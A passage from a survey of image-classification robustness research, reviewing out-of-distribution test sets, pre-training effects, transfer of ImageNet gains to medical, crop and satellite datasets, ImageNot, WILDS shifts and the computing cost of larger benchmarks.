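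Bitterwolf and colleagues used NINCO to compare the advantage of pre-trained networks on classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k and on classes that do not. If the advantage came from exposure to the test classes during pre-training, it should be larger on the overlapping classes, but they found no substantial difference. This is some evidence against exposure as the explanation, though the two groups also differed in difficulty for several networks without pre-training. A more direct test would be to remove the test classes from the pre-training images and train again, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings. This would be much harder for web-scale models, whose training images may include almost any class that a benchmark could use.

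### Test sets and methods in 2025 and 2026

Newer work still relies heavily on the same images. The Torch-Uncertainty library of Lafage and colleagues supplies SVHN, Textures, Places365, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, SSB-hard and NINCO, with the splits from OpenOOD. Using the same sets and splits makes results easier to compare but keeps contaminated sets in use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls ImageNet-O a valuable benchmark, although a fifth of the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues could classify showed an ImageNet class. The paper also describes NINCO and a larger hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. Results on these two sets should count for more than an average that includes Places or SSB-hard.

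*Courtroom Analogy* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) proposes a network that outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities. The distribution combines one component per class, each favouring its own class, with weights that depend on the image. It spreads out when evidence is scarce or the components disagree, and this spread serves as the uncertainty score. Unlike an ensemble, the method needs only one pass through the network. Yoon and Kim report state-of-the-art results on several uncertainty tasks.

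Yoon and Kim also cite recent work that questions whether such a spread is meaningful when a network is trained with only one label per image. Very different distributions can then fit the same training data equally well. A high AUROC would show that the spread separates the chosen test sets, but not that it measures the network's epistemic uncertainty.

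## Whether gains carry over to other datasets

Gains on CIFAR and ImageNet matter mainly if they carry over to other images, such as medical scans or photographs of crops, because few people need a program that classifies the benchmark pictures themselves. Gains may not carry over even from one benchmark to another, since methods that detect unknown classes well on CIFAR-10 often do poorly on ImageNet.

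### Pre-training on shrunken ImageNet pictures

Pre-training means training a network on a large dataset before fine-tuning it on another. In 2018, Kaiming He and colleagues argued that this mainly saves time, because networks trained from scratch for long enough reach similar accuracy. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) replied in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that pre-training also makes networks more robust and better calibrated, even where accuracy stays the same.

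One study shrank the ImageNet pictures to 32×32 pixels, trained Wide ResNets on them, and fine-tuned these networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For the adversarial test, it trained the networks against attacks in both stages, with the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pre-trained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pre-trained |
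|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 87.3% | 87.1% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy under attack | 45.8% | 57.4% | 24.3% | 33.5% |
| Average error with corrupted training labels | 28.7% | 15.9% | 55.4% | 39.1% |
| Calibration error (root mean square) | 6.4% | 2.9% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| AUROC for unknown images | 91.5% | 94.5% | 69.4% | 83.1% |

The attack in the second row was projected gradient descent with 20 steps. AutoAttack is stronger, and RobustBench lists the pre-trained CIFAR-100 network at 28.42% accuracy under it. The third row averages the error over eleven levels of label corruption, from none of the training labels to all of them.

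ImageNet contains many birds, dogs and trucks, so the pre-trained networks might already have learned the CIFAR-10 classes. To test this, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from ImageNet and repeated some of the CIFAR-10 tests. Accuracy under attack fell by only 1.04 points in a smaller network. The average error with corrupted labels was 14.5%, no worse than with all the classes. In a test with very unequal class sizes, removing the related classes raised the error by 2.1 points, while pre-training had lowered it by 9 to 16 points.

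They report no such check for CIFAR-100, where the detection gain was largest. They did remove the overlapping classes in their tests on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with 64×64 images. Pre-training still halved the calibration error there, from 8.5% to 4.2%, but raised the detection AUROC only from 71.8% to 73.9%. Part of the 14-point detection gain on CIFAR-100 may therefore come from classes the model had already seen in pre-training, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

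Pre-training on photographs of scenes, rather than mainly of objects, can also help. It lowered the calibration error on CIFAR-10 to 3.1%, almost as far as pre-training on ImageNet did. With corrupted labels on CIFAR-100, however, it lowered the average error only to 49.5%, compared with 39.1% for ImageNet.

The study provides good evidence that extra training on ordinary photographs helps with other ordinary photographs. It included no X-rays, microscope slides or satellite images, so it can't show whether the gains extend to them.

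### Six practical datasets

In 2019, Simon Kornblith and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on 12 other datasets after fine-tuning. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt pointed out that all 12 consisted of images from the web. They chose six datasets that experts had collected for a practical purpose, four of them from Kaggle competitions.

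They fine-tuned 19 networks on each dataset, with ImageNet accuracies from 56.5% (AlexNet) to 83.4%, and tuned the training settings extensively. Across all 19, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on the practical tasks. The table covers only networks with more than 70% ImageNet accuracy. The slope is the gain on the practical task, scored from 0 to 100, for each extra percentage point of ImageNet accuracy. The last column is the slope multiplied by 13.

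| Dataset | Task | Training images | Correlation | Slope | Predicted gain as ImageNet accuracy rises from 70% to 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | Name the animal | 14,071 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| APTOS 2019 | Grade diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Human Protein Atlas | Identify proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 3.8 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detect skin cancer | 46,372 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
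| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnose a crop disease | 17,118 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellite images | 21,600 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

On four of the six datasets, models newer than VGG, a 2014 design, brought almost no improvement. The predicted gain on cassava leaves is about 11 more correctly classified images out of the 4,279 in the test set.

A flat line can also mean that a task is too easy to separate good networks from better ones. This explains the result on EuroSAT, where every network with more than 60% ImageNet accuracy scored over 98.5%. The eye-disease task had clear room for improvement, but a better ImageNet architecture did not help. Its score measures agreement with doctors' grades, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Stronger colour and geometric augmentation alone raised the score by about 0.03. With larger images and extra data as well, a ResNet-50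 reached 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 only 0.890. The winning competition entry, an ensemble, scored 0.936.

Fang and colleagues also ruled out their own procedure as the cause, since it reproduced the strong correlation between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 accuracy. Neither the number of classes nor the size of the networks explained the difference. The low correlations are weaker evidence than the slopes, because leaving out the weakest networks narrows the range of ImageNet scores, which tends to lower any correlation. On the skin-cancer task, the trend was stronger for plain accuracy than for the area under the ROC curve, which is the better measure here because only 8.8% of the images show cancer.

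The results for augmentation were also mixed. Pre-training a ResNet-50 with AugMix improved its ImageNet accuracy but not its results on the camera-trap and eye-disease tasks, whereas RandAugment improved both. Changing the pre-training data sometimes helped. The largest CLIP model beat all the ImageNet networks on four of the six datasets.

### The same ranking on ImageNot

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether a very different dataset would have favoured the same architectures as ImageNet. They built one with 1,000 classes and 1,000 training images per class from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned web images. For the classes, they chose WordNet nouns that are not ImageNet classes, such as "cleats" and "batter". They then used a language model trained only on text to find the images whose captions were closest to each noun's dictionary definition,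 and nobody checked the resulting labels.

ImageNet and ImageNot look different enough that a network could identify which one an image came from 97.0% of the time. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine architectures, ranging from AlexNet to EfficientNetV2, from scratch on ImageNot. The architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although accuracy was much lower, at about 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%. Relative progress also matched, with EfficientNetV2 about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets (0.85/0.57 on ImageNet and 0.60/0.40 on ImageNot).

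Researchers who know the expected order of the networks could keep tuning one until it reaches its expected rank. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt gave every architecture the same tuning budget and widened the search only if some network failed to train. They also picked architectures that marked a clear change in design, and large differences are easier to reproduce than the half-point gains in many recent papers. On CIFAR-10, where they repeated each run three times, the results of most of the best networks overlapped.

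Networks pre-trained on ImageNot did worse on CIFAR-10 than those pre-trained on ImageNet, most clearly when only the last layer was retrained. Noisy labels can evidently be good enough for comparing architectures but still produce less useful features.

### Ranking, accuracy and practical value

The findings from ImageNot and from the six practical datasets are compatible. Suppose network B beats network A by 85% to 80% on ImageNet, by 60% to 56% on ImageNot and by 89.2% to 89.1% on cassava leaves. B ranks first each time, but its accuracy drops by 25 points between ImageNet and ImageNot, so its ImageNet score is a poor predictor of its accuracy on other datasets. On cassava leaves, B classifies only one more image in a thousand correctly than A, which may not justify using B if it is slower.

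As with ImageNetV2, accuracy can fall sharply even when the classes stay the same. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt found that networks trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on LAIONet, a version of ImageNet rebuilt by searching captions, than on ImageNet itself. They attribute the drop to the way ImageNet's makers chose pictures by looking at them, which favoured stereotypical views of each object. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews such comparisons and concludes that rankings are largely stable across new image sets and scoring methods, while finer comparisons depend more on the measure.

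The source of the images probably also matters. ImageNot changed the classes and the labelling, but its pictures still come from the web. Fang and colleagues suspect that ImageNet accuracy is a good predictor of accuracy mainly on other web images. Visual similarity to ImageNet can't be the whole explanation, though, because better networks improved accuracy most on the protein slides, which look nothing like ImageNet.

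The training procedures also differed. ImageNot has a million training images and leaves much room for improvement, whereas the practical datasets have a few thousand to 46,000 images and the networks started from ImageNet weights. But training from scratch does not guarantee agreement with ImageNet. Fang and colleagues cite a 2021 study of 500 convolutional architectures, by Lukas Tuggener and others, in which ImageNet accuracy predicted performance on other datasets poorly for networks trained from scratch and better after fine-tuning. Training the nine ImageNot architectures on a million microscope images would help separate the effect of the image source from that of the training procedure.

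A single ranking of models is least useful when the models have different strengths. *LOVM* (2023) tried to predict which vision-language model would do best on a new task. Ranking the models by ImageNet accuracy gives the same order for every task, but the actual order changed between tasks. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) examines whether small ImageNet gains carry over for models pre-trained without labels. It uses relabelled ImageNet pictures, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, all of which keep ImageNet's class names. Agreement among these sets would make a small ImageNet gain more credible, but it would be little evidence that the gain carries over to eye scans or cassava leaves.

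### Which measures predict behaviour after a shift

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tested whether a developer with only one dataset can use calibration or adversarial robustness on it to predict how a network will handle new conditions. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine pre-trained architectures. They tested each network on new images from the dataset it was fine-tuned on and on other datasets with the same classes. This gave 172 pairs of a fine-tuning dataset and another dataset, drawn from 36 datasets that included drawings, car interiors, wildlife photographs and tissue slides.

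Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on the original dataset was the best single predictor of accuracy after the shift. Accuracy on corrupted or attacked images also predicted it, but mostly because networks that did well on those images were more accurate on the original dataset. When the researchers adjusted for original accuracy, much as effective robustness does, the other measures added little. Robustness on the usual shifted versions of ImageNet likewise added little predictive value beyond clean ImageNet accuracy.

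The networks were not adversarially trained, so these results are weak evidence about the networks at the top of RobustBench. Among the networks tested, robustness to attack carried over better than the other measures did. Networks that withstood attacks better on the original images also tended to do so on the shifted ones.

Calibration carried over least well. Networks that were well calibrated on the original images were often not well calibrated on the new ones, whereas Minderer and colleagues had found that calibration on ImageNet largely predicted calibration on its shifted versions. Calibration on corrupted images was a better predictor of calibration on the new images than calibration on the originals, which is one practical use for computed corruptions.

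The relation between original and shifted accuracy varied greatly between pairs of datasets:

- In some pairs, the two rose together along a clear line.
- In others, networks with nearly the same original accuracy had very different accuracies after the shift.
- Sometimes every network failed after the shift.
- Sometimes there was no clear relation at all.

Higher accuracy on the original data was never systematically associated with lower accuracy on the shifted data. This result concerns whole test sets, so it is compatible with the reversals that Salaudeen and colleagues later found within subsets. Averages over tasks can also hide opposite effects. For example, calibration correlated strongly with accuracy on shifted data for both wildlife photographs and satellite images, but in opposite directions.

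The best predictor was accuracy on another shifted dataset. This suggests that testing a hospital's classifier on images from a second hospital would be more informative than testing it again on images from the first.

### Hospitals, cameras and regions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets, most of them of images, in which such changes of source occur naturally. One has 455,954 pieces of tissue slides from five hospitals and tests whether networks can recognise tumours at a hospital that supplied no training images. Another has 203,029 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras and tests networks on cameras not used in training. Unlike a computed blur, a new camera changes the background, the lighting and the mix of species all at once.

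On every dataset, models trained in the standard way were substantially less accurate after the shift, and existing methods for dealing with shifts did not close the gap. Koh and colleagues also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

In other tasks the test includes the same groups as training but in different proportions. If a share q_d of the test images comes from group d, and the network's accuracy on that group is a_d, then

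overall accuracy = q₁ × a₁ + q₂ × a₂ + … .

One network that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. The same network would score 53.1% on a test set with nine American images for every African one, and 44.1% on a set with equal numbers. Koh and colleagues therefore judge networks on this task by their accuracy in the region where they do worst.

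WILDS includes only shifts that clearly lowered performance, so it can't be used to estimate how often a change of data source lowers performance. Its makers tried and rejected several other shifts, including a test of object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations.

### The cost of larger tests

Much robustness research in 2026 still uses CIFAR, partly because it requires less computing power. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) work at the German Aerospace Center and are interested in degraded images from real sensors, but they ran all the experiments in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* on CIFAR-10, citing its "manageable size". They found that adding noise to 10% of the training images was enough to improve accuracy on noisy test images considerably, with little loss on clean ones.

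CIFAR-10 is small enough that the experiments could combine three kinds of degradation, three strengths, nine proportions of degraded images and ten repetitions, for up to 810 training runs. A pass through ImageNet involves more than 1,200 times as many pixel values, so a single ImageNet run with the same number of passes would process more data than all 810 together. The repetitions make the result reliable for CIFAR-10, but they provide no evidence about larger images.

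Attacks add to the computation required. For this reason, when Wang (2026) tested a new final layer for adversarially trained networks on ImageNet in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, he or she used only 10 training images per class for fine-tuning and five validation images per class for testing. Robust accuracy rose by 1.5 to 2.7 points for the four networks tested. With 5,000 test images, a score near 60% has a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 0.2 on the full validation set. If the scores before and after came from separate samples, the gains would be about 1.5 to 3 times the standard error of the difference. The gains also depend on an attack that Wang designed for the new layer, and independent attacks might find more failures.

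Even this reduced ImageNet test revealed a failure that a study limited to CIFAR would have missed. An ordinary final layer multiplies an image's features by a set of weights for each class. A simpler version of Wang's idea instead chooses the class whose average features are closest to the image's. This raised one network's accuracy under a standard attack by 4.6 points on CIFAR-100 but failed on ImageNet, which Wang attributes to the much larger number of classes.

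Training from scratch on a second large dataset takes a lot of computing time. Salaudeen and Hardt estimate that reproducing their ImageNot training runs takes 800 GPU hours, not counting the search for good settings, compared with 40 for CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning their ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 took about eight GPU hours.

The computation required is a weaker reason for leaving out practical datasets than for leaving out ImageNet. All six datasets in Fang and colleagues' study have fewer training images than CIFAR-10, though the images are larger. At 224×224 pixels, one pass through each involves about 3 to 45 times as many pixel values as a pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 1,200 times as many for ImageNet. Fang and colleagues suggest using average accuracy across their six datasets as a benchmark. For four of the six, average accuracy on the other five predicted the ranking of networks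 better than ImageNet accuracy did.
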